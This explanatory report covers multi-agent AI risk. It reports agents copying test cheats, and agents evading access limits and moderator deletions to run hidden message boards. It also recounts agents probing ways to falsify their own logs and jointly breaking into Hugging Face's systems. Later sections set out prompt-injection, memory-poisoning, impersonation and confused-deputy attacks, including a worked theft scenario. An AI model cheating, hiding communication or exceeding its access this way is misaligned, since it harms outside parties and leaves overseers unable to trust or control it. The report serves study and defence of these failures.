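Rejecting cheats may not stop them from spreading, even if accepting them encourages copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 34% of those agents cheated.

That is half the 68% who cheated after the audit. The two experiments differ in several ways, but one possible reason for the lower rate is that the next cheat is less likely to pass when a reviewer reads the code. A natural next step would be to test what happens when the rejected cheat is deleted from the record, which Vaid didn't do.

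Warnings worked well if they came before the cheat was accepted. When the cheat had no label, a chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 64% to 21%. In a separate comparison, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning about an accepted one. This may partly explain why DeepMind's objectors failed, since they could complain only after the grader had accepted the false proofs.

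Repeating the warning also reduced cheating. With one unlabelled cheat in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Where the message appears also seems to matter. When an honest agent's explanation for aborting appeared as a note in the record, 78 of 84 agents still copied the accepted cheat, compared with 81 without the note. An endorsement from the cheating agent also made no difference, perhaps because it added nothing to what the agent's code already showed.

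A warning can come earlier still, in the agent's own instructions. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) studied ideas that spread by persuading agents to pass them on, such as a passion for whale welfare or for AI supremacy. A brief warning made agents almost immune to these ideas. It might work less well against cheating, because a reward hack helps agents finish their work, whereas these ideas distracted them from it.

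News of what happened to a peer can also raise or lower compliance. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested purchasing agents whose instructions mentioned an environmental regulation, but whose cheapest suppliers lacked the relevant certificate. When enforcement was weak, Grok 4.1 Fast complied 8% of the time, but news that a peer had been fined raised this to 92%. News that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance significantly in only two of the twelve models. For the hospital, a visible penalty for the half-box order might therefore deter cheating more than a quiet correction would, although Vaid's audit line included a penalty and most agents still cheated.

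### From one cheat to a network

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no submission had a label. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

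Not all of this was copying. The planted cheat had six neighbours, or about 3% of the 191 other agents, so most of the 11% that cheated in the first round can't have seen it. They had seen honest code fail, and the separate test with six failing teammates suggests that this can be enough to make some agents cheat. The size of the group doesn't seem to be the cause, as only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty. (Size can matter for other behaviour. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that it changed which biases emerged when models played a coordination game.)

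Cheating seems to spread among agents more like a simple contagion, where one exposure can be enough, than a complex contagion, where agents copy a forbidden act only after several others have done it. In Vaid's planted records, a single accepted cheat produced most of the effect. Cheating by GPT-5.6 Luna rose only from 96% to 100% when the records showed three accepted cheats instead of one. Cheating also reached slightly more agents in random networks (34%) than in clustered ones (26%), as expected under simple contagion, though the experiment had little power to detect the difference.

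In the network experiment, none of the 3,055 agents working on a second problem cheated, although the same kind of planted cheat was there to copy. So the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task, and seeing it on one problem is a weak basis for predicting what would happen in a company's network.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, help to explain why the task matters. They trained small models until they cheated, then showed their code to other agents, whose own passing code became the example for the next agent in a chain. While cheats are rare, their share grows if

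R = k × θ / u > 1

Here k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats when exactly one of those examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it solves the problem honestly when none of them is. R resembles kp in the earlier branching model, except that honest solutions now dilute the cheats. If k is 5 and θ is 10%, then on an easy problem with u = 80%, R is 0.63 and the cheat dies out. On a hard problem with u = 30%, R is 1.67 and the cheat spreads. The 34 problems left in the DeepMind run were probably hard in this way.

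As the cheat spread through one chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive after the original source had left. Cheating could also spread without any code, when the trained models wrote plans and other agents carried them out.

### Why some models copy and others don't

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Hu and colleagues found a very different ordering among earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 copied one type of cheat in 52% to 85% of submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%.

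Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it is unwilling, but also because it doesn't recognise the cheat or can't implement it. GPT-5.5 also looked less resistant when its first attempt failed and it could see the test results. With ten examples, it then cheated in 25% of these cases. Difficulty is unlikely to explain Claude Opus 5.5's resistance, because it had to understand the faulty test to report it.

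Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, found a much smaller overall effect than Vaid. They put 1,260 agents, built on seven models, into teams with a scripted teammate. Like Vaid, they used programming problems with a faulty test, but the teammate only described what it had done and didn't show its code. The share of agents that cheated was 62.9% with a silent teammate, 66.2% when the teammate admitted cheating, and 55.7% when it said it had left the test failing and explained why.

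Models varied widely around the average. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time at baseline, 98% after the admission and 45% after the honest message. The two Claude models never cheated, and usually told the user what the teammate had done. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, and in 86% of cases it had written the forbidden answer into its code before the teammate spoke.

These agents often cheated even when alone. Ozer and colleagues had told all of them that passing every test meant acceptance and that they had already failed three times, so many were already likely to cheat and a peer could add little. The results suggest that a peer mainly influences agents that haven't yet decided what to do. A peer can also give agents an excuse. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice after hearing a teammate admit to cheating, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate, and several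 described it as the team's norm.

### Drift without any change to the agent

The agents in Vaid's experiments kept the same weights throughout, and the rule against cheating stayed in their instructions. An agent that would have followed the rule with an empty record broke it when the record contained a cheat. The drift began outside the agent, as it did with the supplier's changed catalogue, but here it led the agent to break a rule it could still read. Drift can also be gradual for the group but sudden for each member. In the networks, total cheating rose over several rounds, while individual agents switched to cheating from one round to the next.

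So how often an agent invents a violation is a poor guide to how often it will adopt one. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, report the same gap for more harmful acts. Agents carried them out in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they took over unsafe work that someone else had started.

It is less clear how long the change lasts. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so little of the habit carried over. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.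 It is unknown how often a first cheat appears in ordinary use, or whether other kinds of rule-breaking spread in the same way.

Restarting the hospital's nine other purchasing agents might clear a habit they had picked up, but the half-box order would still be marked "approved" in the file the next time they opened it.

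## What happened when isolated agents found ways to communicate?

In mid-2026, agents that OpenAI was running separately began leaving one another messages through channels nobody had planned. In May and June, agents doing web research turned a public wiki into a message board. In July, agents taking a hacking test built another board on a server inside OpenAI and used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

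### A message board on a German wiki

The wiki case became public in September 2026, when collusion.wiki published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* by Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. The agents had timed research tasks, usually with five questions each. In one example, an agent had almost 16 minutes to answer the first question and then waited more than 43 minutes for the next. It could search the web while it waited, but it didn't know the next question. OpenAI intended the agents only to read the web, but they found a way to write to it.

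The agents mostly used DSEWiki, a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The first posts, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. On 16 June the agents began messaging one another directly, and they made about 13,000 edits over the next week, according to the software developer Simon Willison. They asked for answers, pooled their results and shared ways around the limits on their network access. One agent posted such a method on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another claimed it had worked.

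A human moderator noticed the spam on 2 June and started to remove it. On 19 June an agent realised that the deletions were in alphabetical order, so it saved a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ".

The researchers found about 18,000 posts across several sites. The Reuters story that broke the news reported more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki alone, while SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported roughly 17,000. The researchers could see the agents' posts but not their reasoning, and they don't know whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

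### A second board inside OpenAI

The agents in the July case were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data proving it had succeeded. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them in parallel, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no direct internet access. But they could all install software from the same internal package server, Artifactory, which made the server a shared environment.

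Agents had been leaving notes on this server since the spring. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, an agent in a training run on 12 May needed a file it couldn't reach, so it wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. They could do this without breaking in because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

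Heavy use by agents brought the server down, and on 6 July OpenAI switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were posting again the next day. Many of them ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply during the run. Wiping the server did not remove this behaviour because it was in the model's weights.

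The most detailed account of the following days is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. The raw data contains 1.2 million entries because the agents had to split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 agents, no more than about 6% of them used the board.

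The agents began communicating late on 8 July, when one asked for help with a task it had concluded was impossible. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted almost 2,000 messages. One of them reasoned, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

According to collusion.wiki, separate groups of agents probably created the two boards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains why messages on the second board began with "zz". But the prefix put a page last in line for deletion on the wiki, whereas on the server it put a message at the top, because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The shared prefix is therefore weak evidence that the boards were connected.

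### How separate runs became one system

Both cases had the same four ingredients:

| Ingredient | The wiki | The package server |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | Each agent worked through its own timed questions | Each agent had its own sandbox and its own program to break into |
| The same model or similar tasks | Many agents faced similar series of questions | About 95% of the attackers ran on one model, and some agents had identical tasks |
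| A shared place to write | A public wiki | A server that supplied software to every sandbox |
| Answers worth sharing | Answers to timed questions | Ways to pass a test that seemed impossible |

At first, the agents on the server affected one another only by accident. An agent looking for a way to cheat saw traces of other agents' downloads and inferred that those agents existed. Once it posted a question and another agent replied, the two runs became a multi-agent system that OpenAI had not set up.

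The agents probably found it easier to communicate because they used the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense, perhaps because the sender and the reader were near-copies working on similar problems.

The board also preserved work after an agent's run ended. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. While it was active, the new agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to the new agent.

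With a coordinator, the agents could do things that made no sense for any of them alone. Some agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn how the scoring worked. Recruiters looked for agents in this position and sometimes pressed them hard to take part.

The agents also developed rules for working together. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. A few hours later, another agent independently had the same idea and invited replies, and others eventually copied the practice. Agents could also claim a file, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. For example, one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then treated their silence as consent.

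Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically on 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name. At least 19 of them published keys, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature, treating it much as the payments agent treats the word "approved" in the hospital's order file.

### A mistaken belief and an attack

OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. That estimate could be consistent with OpenAI's 22%, because OpenAI's scoring did not check which flaw an agent had used, so agents may have solved some tasks in unintended ways.

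Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting these flags. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw. OpenAI had not included this check in its version of the test.

The founder passed the mistaken belief on to its successor through its notes, much as the glove planner passed on its wrong quantity. The belief was also hard to correct, because an agent could test it only by submitting a flag, which ended its run. Hundreds of agents went on looking for ways to fool a scorer that didn't exist, and they turned to Hugging Face mainly hoping to find clues about how the scorer worked.

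On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posted them on the board. (Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials, while OpenAI counts 14.) Over the next three days, agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data and code.

About 700 of the 1,200 agents took part in the attack. Among the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% joined, although some may have joined only briefly. Participation rose steeply from about 20% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. Similarly, in the controlled experiments, seeing one agent cheat successfully led others to cheat. But agents on the board also gave one another direct assignments, so copying can't explain all of the increase.

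The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of these methods, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

The attack shrank partly by luck. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know which. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

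### Who knew what, and when

Several people saw parts of this activity before the attack:

| Date | What happened | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents used the server's first message board and reached the internet | A team inside OpenAI |
| 2 June | Agents filled DSEWiki with links | The wiki's moderator |
| 21–26 June | Computers linked to OpenAI visited DSEWiki, and agents stopped posting on 22 June | Probably some OpenAI staff |
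| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| 4–6 July | The package server failed, and OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI's security responders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The public |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the ExploitGym runs | OpenAI's security responders |
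| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

The responders on 27 June traced the activity to ExploitGym and knew that agents were using the package server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI paused some evaluations in early July but didn't shut down the test for good until 22 days after the alert.

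Even after the rebuild on 6 July, the leaders of the incident response didn't understand that the board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The alert and the outage looked like ordinary security problems, and the responders fixed the vulnerabilities they found. But the agents still had similar impossible tasks and a server where they could leave messages.

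It is less certain what OpenAI knew about the wiki. The researchers infer that it had found the board, because agent activity collapsed a day after the first visits from computers linked to the company. The final edits came on 1 and 2 July. OpenAI has confirmed the incident, but its public statement did not say when the company learned of it, according to *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026).

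### Three explanations

OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. It puts much of the emphasis on infrastructure and missing safeguards. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure the models' full hacking ability. The agents also ran without the instructions and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary tests after the attack, adding the product instructions and software cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold in some cases. OpenAI has since tightened its network isolation.

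That effect is large, but the tests measured attacks on infrastructure, not whether agents would use a message board if they found one. OpenAI also says that during training it had rewarded some solutions that involved copying hidden answers or using tools outside the task, and that both behaviors became more common as training went on.

Wijk and colleagues focus on why the agents were willing to attack Hugging Face. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group learn how to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings. A better sandbox might have prevented the attack without changing the agents' willingness to take part.

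This account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model behind about 5% of the attackers. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators could not question the unreleased model behind the other 95%.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry to seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they mark. They also admit that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions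 about editing and redaction.

Critics focus on what OpenAI didn't disclose. The inquiry covered a period that began four days after the wiki activity collapsed, and neither August report mentions the wiki. Mowshowitz calls this a cover-up, partly because OpenAI also left the wiki out of its answer to members of Congress who had asked about similar cases. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in that report.

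Von Arx doubts that the Hugging Face attack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki incident. Outside pressure after disclosure might have led OpenAI to take message boards more seriously. But OpenAI's responders knew about a board on 27 June and let the run continue, so more information might not have been enough to prevent the attack.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. On 16 September it released a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. No US law required disclosure, according to Nolan, and TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit neatly into the European Union's categories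 of serious incident.

### Could this happen in ordinary deployments?

The boards show that removing direct messages between agents doesn't necessarily isolate them, as the view that loose links spread failures predicted. The package server was meant to supply software, and agents could exchange messages through it only because they could also create entries that other agents could see.

The Hugging Face case is weak evidence of how often this happens, because it combined weakened safeguards, impossible tasks, budgets that let some agents run for days, and a model trained for persistence and collaboration. The board also attracted the agents with the most reason to cheat, so the behaviour of its 1,200 users reveals little about the many thousands of agents that never joined.

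However, Mowshowitz points out that the wiki agents had ordinary research tasks, so agents can behave this way without being told to hack something. But the public record doesn't establish which safeguards those agents had, and they too worked for an AI developer rather than a customer.

People disagree about whether such boards will remain rare. Clark expects agents to find ways to communicate more often as they become more capable. Several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July case had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, and agents from other companies have done so too. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers quickly found more affected sites after the wiki report. But OpenAI's review of one training run found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly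 flat, even as serious cases increased. Nobody has published a comparable rate for agents in everyday use.

Many company systems lack some of the four ingredients. The hospital's purchasing agent and the supplier's sales agent may use different models, and they have different goals, so they have less reason to exchange tricks. The hospital's ten ward agents are more like OpenAI's. They run on the same model, do the same job and can all write to the order file. If the approval program kept rejecting orders that the wards needed, one agent could use the "item" column to tell the others about a workaround.

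## What can an attacker do through the links between agents?

An attacker who can get one agent to read their text can sometimes use that text to control another agent they cannot contact directly. The OpenAI agents passed instructions to one another through a package server not designed for messaging. An outsider can exploit the same kind of link if any agent in the system reads text the outsider controls.

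Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguished four positions where an attacker can start. In the glove order, an outsider could edit a web page that an agent reads, a hospital employee could type a malicious request, the supplier could run a dishonest sales agent, or someone could take over the order file. The outsider starts with the least power and so depends most on the links between agents.

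### Why an agent can't reliably tell data from instructions

A language model receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a supplier's web page as one stream of text, and all of it influences what the model writes next. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the operator's part more weight, but the model learns this only as a tendency. Databases handle a similar problem better because a program can send the command and the data separately, and the database never runs the data as a command.

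Agents can't ignore everything in their data that looks like an instruction, because they need to act on some of it. If a catalogue contains a request to order gloves by the carton, the purchasing agent should change its order. If it contains a request to pay into a new account, that could be a real change or an attempted theft. Telling which requires knowing who wrote the request and whether they had the right to make it, and the text alone can't prove either.

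Newer models resist standard attacks much better than older ones. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 tests per model, planting instructions in the data of agents doing office, banking and travel tasks. Without extra protection, the attacks succeeded in 36.1% of tests with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none with GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's score doesn't mean it is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model in a large-scale trial.

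### What changes when another agent reads the output

When one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent often can't tell where each part came from. The sales agent's software can record that a sentence came from a web page, but once the agent copies that sentence into a message, it looks like the supplier's own words. The receiving agent may also treat the sender as its user, whose instructions it should follow.

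Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can defeat a group of agents even if each one has strong protection. For protection, they used CaMeL, which divides an agent's work between two models. One model sees only the user's request and writes a fixed program of steps. The other reads outside text, for example to summarise it, but can't use any tools. A planted instruction can spoil the summary but can't add a step to the program.

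The researchers gave this protection to three agents and asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of some job applicants. A coordinator got the applicants' details from a database agent, summarised them and asked a notification agent to send Julie the summary. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinator and the database agent both kept to their programs. But the coordinator's request to the notification agent included the summary, which carried the planted instruction. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent's program gained an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

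Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses from one agent to another. They prove it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents if one of the agents' tools can return untrusted text. The proof assumes that users can ask for any combination of the available tools, and it shows only that at least one request is vulnerable.

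In the larger set of tests, protecting each agent separately still stopped nearly every attack:

| Model | Success with no CaMeL | Success with CaMeL on each agent | Success with CaMeL extended to handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

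The middle column represents about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of them through boundary laundering. Sending instructions and outside data separately between agents stopped those too. The researchers adapted the attacks from a test for single agents, so an attacker who deliberately targeted the handoffs would probably do better. (Flash Lite's low starting rate may not reflect good judgement, since it completed only 28% of the harmless tasks.)

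A planted instruction can also tell an agent to copy it into everything the agent writes, whereas an ordinary error spreads only if other agents happen to repeat it. *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed that such instructions can replicate from agent to agent like a computer virus, even when the agents don't share all their messages.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, compared 14 routes into a six-agent system for analysing financial documents, using 50 versions of each attack. Attacks through tool output succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 31% for messages between agents, 28% for the coordinator's management of the work, and 19% for the user's own input. These figures are probably too high for current systems, because the models date from 2024 and the study reports the worst result among three models for each route. But a filter on the user's input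 would miss the three most successful groups of attacks.

### A theft through the glove order

Under the hospital's existing rule, a clerk must confirm any new bank account by telephone. A criminal could get around this by combining several attacks:

| What happens | Type of attack | Why it works |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal takes over the delivery-tracking service that the sales agent uses and hides an instruction among the delivery dates | Compromised tool | The sales agent has used the service safely for months |
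| The sales agent follows the instruction and enters the criminal's account number in an order | Prompt injection | The dates and the instruction arrive in the same text |
| The sales agent adds a note in a hospital clerk's name, confirming the account | False identity | The order file doesn't record who wrote each entry |
| The purchasing agent approves the order and saves a note that the account is genuine | Poisoned memory | The rule requires a clerk's confirmation, and the file seems to contain one |
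| The payments agent sends $2,000 to the criminal | Confused deputy | The order is marked "approved", and the payments agent has the authority to pay |

The criminal never contacts the hospital. The theft can continue even if the supplier discovers the problem and stops using the tracking service. The sales agent may copy the account number from the last order into the next one, and the purchasing agent will find its own note that the account is legitimate. To recover, both organisations would have to find and correct every record that came from the original attack. Yang and colleagues found that researchers study this kind of recovery less directly than prevention.

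### Poisoned memory and borrowed authority

Memory poisoning means putting false information where an agent will look it up later. Abuadbba, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security*, give the example of agents that respond to computer intrusions. A false entry that marks one type of alert as always harmless could make them repeatedly dismiss real alarms, even though their models and tools haven't changed. If several agents share the memory, one false entry can mislead them all.

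In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on live agents. The agents had their own email accounts, chat accounts and permanent storage, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher persuaded an agent named Ash to help write a "constitution" for its chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the researcher could still edit the document.

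The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed those people from the server when asked to enforce it. Ash shared the constitution with another agent without being told to. An owner who checked Ash's memory would have found the same link as before, because the harmful changes were in the linked document.

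A confused deputy is an agent that has authority the attacker lacks and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK describes a purchasing agent with broad access to email, contracts and financial systems. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the purchasing agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

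An attacker can exploit a confused deputy without showing it a malicious instruction. In the glove theft, the payments agent reads only an approved order, so training it to resist prompt injection wouldn't help. The agent would need a way to check whether the approval was valid.

### False identities and compromised tools

In the study by Shapira and colleagues, another researcher changed their display name to match Ash's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a private channel, where Ash couldn't see the earlier conversation, and Ash accepted the false name. It deleted its memory and instruction files and gave the researcher administrative access.

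Checking the permanent ID in every channel would have helped, but agents that work across several services may not have one reliable ID to check. Agents also use secret keys to prove who they are to other software. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an attacker who steals an agent's key can impersonate that agent, and that sharing keys between agents makes theft easier.

Digital signatures can show who sent a message. Paul and Nandy report that signing messages and recording everyone who contributed to them cut the success rate of attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. But a signature can't prove that the sender wasn't deceived. In the glove theft, the sales agent writes the false entry itself and would sign it correctly. The record of contributors would be more useful than the signature, provided it showed that the account number came from a delivery-tracking service.

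Tools add another weakness because agents choose them by reading their descriptions. In Paul and Nandy's tests, attacks hidden in these descriptions succeeded 42% of the time. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that attackers can publish tools or agents under names similar to those of legitimate ones, and that a tool may load untrusted code after an organisation has approved it. A criminal can also replace a supplier's agent through the same loose interface that lets the supplier upgrade it without disturbing the hospital.

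### How far does one compromised agent reach?

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated financial company. Seven specialist agents, all running on GPT-4o mini, handled requests such as bank transfers. A final decision stage, using the same model, was set up to reject a request if a required specialist objected. The researchers tested 12 attack scenarios with 100 requests each, half of which triggered the attack.

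They compared each attacked run with a clean run of the same request and scored how much every agent's output had changed. Harm amplification is the total change across all the agents divided by the change in the agents under attack:

amplification = change in all agents / change in attacked agents

These are the average results without any defences:

| Attack | Success rate | Amplification | Harm score (0 to 1) |
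|---|---|---|---|
| One compromised specialist | 58% | 3.9 | 0.18 |
| Several specialists working together | 69% | 1.5 | 0.30 |
| False information in shared context | 71% | 1.6 | 0.33 |
| Delayed or recurring attack | 60% | 1.5 | 0.49 |

The amplification ratio can never be below 1, because the total includes the attacked agents, and it tends to fall as the attacker targets more agents. If six agents all change by the same amount, the ratio is 6 when one of them is under attack and 2 when three are. So the 3.9 doesn't show that a single compromised agent is the most dangerous case, and the harm scores suggest the opposite.

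Some of the change may also be harmless. If the fraud specialist detects a suspicious figure and rejects a transfer it approved in the clean run, part of the scoring counts this as a deviation, even though the agent worked as intended.

The success rates are a better guide to where a system is vulnerable. Attacks succeeded 88% of the time when a compromised risk specialist understated the danger of a request, 44% when a specialist changed a stock price, and 42% when one redirected a transfer. Rahman and colleagues think this is because later agents use the risk rating to judge whether the whole request is legitimate. The payments agent similarly relies entirely on the approval of the hospital's purchasing agent.

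### Slow attacks and learned trust

An attack can look like normal adaptation if it happens slowly enough. Organisations want their agents to learn which suppliers are reliable and to stop asking about routine matters, but an attacker can provide the experience that the agents learn from.

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a clerk to approve a new seller's first 20 orders, then starts paying that seller in advance for orders of up to $20,000. A dishonest seller could fill 20 orders of $100 each, losing $10 on every one to keep its prices attractive. It would then have spent $200 for the chance to take $20,000 and deliver nothing. The agent's trust in the seller fits all the evidence it has, but 20 honest small orders are weak evidence about a large one, because cheating on a $100 order would have gained the seller very little.

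Hidden triggers work in a similar way. In Rahman and colleagues' delayed attacks, the agents behaved normally for two requests and attacked on every third. These attacks had the highest harm score, and a test with one or two requests would have missed them. The constitution that Ash helped write also seemed harmless at first. The researcher added the dangerous rules only after Ash had accepted it.

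An attacker can also exploit unintended drift, such as the purchasing agent's old note that the supplier's account changes were fine. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a related weakness in which a system checks an agent's permissions only at startup and keeps relying on the result after circumstances change.

Yang and colleagues count drift as a security failure only if it violates a stated limit or protected property. Under that definition, the hospital would need a rule such as "no advance payments above $2,000 without a clerk" to distinguish a security failure from ordinary learning. Attackers could plausibly steer agents towards a different goal over long periods, but Yang and colleagues found little direct evidence on whether this works.

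### Are groups of agents less secure than single agents?

Splitting a job between agents can give an attacker more ways in, but it can also put more barriers in the way. Suppose any agent has a 30% chance of obeying a planted instruction. If three agents all read outside text and can all make payments, the attacker needs to fool only one of them. The chance of success is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%

If the attacker has to fool all three in turn, the chance is

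0.3³ = 2.7%

Both calculations assume that the agents' decisions are independent, which is doubtful if they share a model. The second also assumes that each agent makes its own check. If the later agents accept whatever they receive, as the payments agent does, the chance goes back up to 30%.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared how single agents and 12 multi-agent arrangements handled harmful requests involving a web browser, a desktop computer or programming. With GPT-4o, the multi-agent arrangements completed more harmful requests than the single agent in 27 of the 36 comparisons, fewer in seven and the same number in two.

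The share of harmful requests that the agents completed depended heavily on how they were arranged. On browser tasks, a single agent completed 10%, a coordinator with two specialists completed 38%, and four specialists that communicated directly completed 7%. On programming tasks, a single agent completed 9.4% and a chain of four completed 42.5%.

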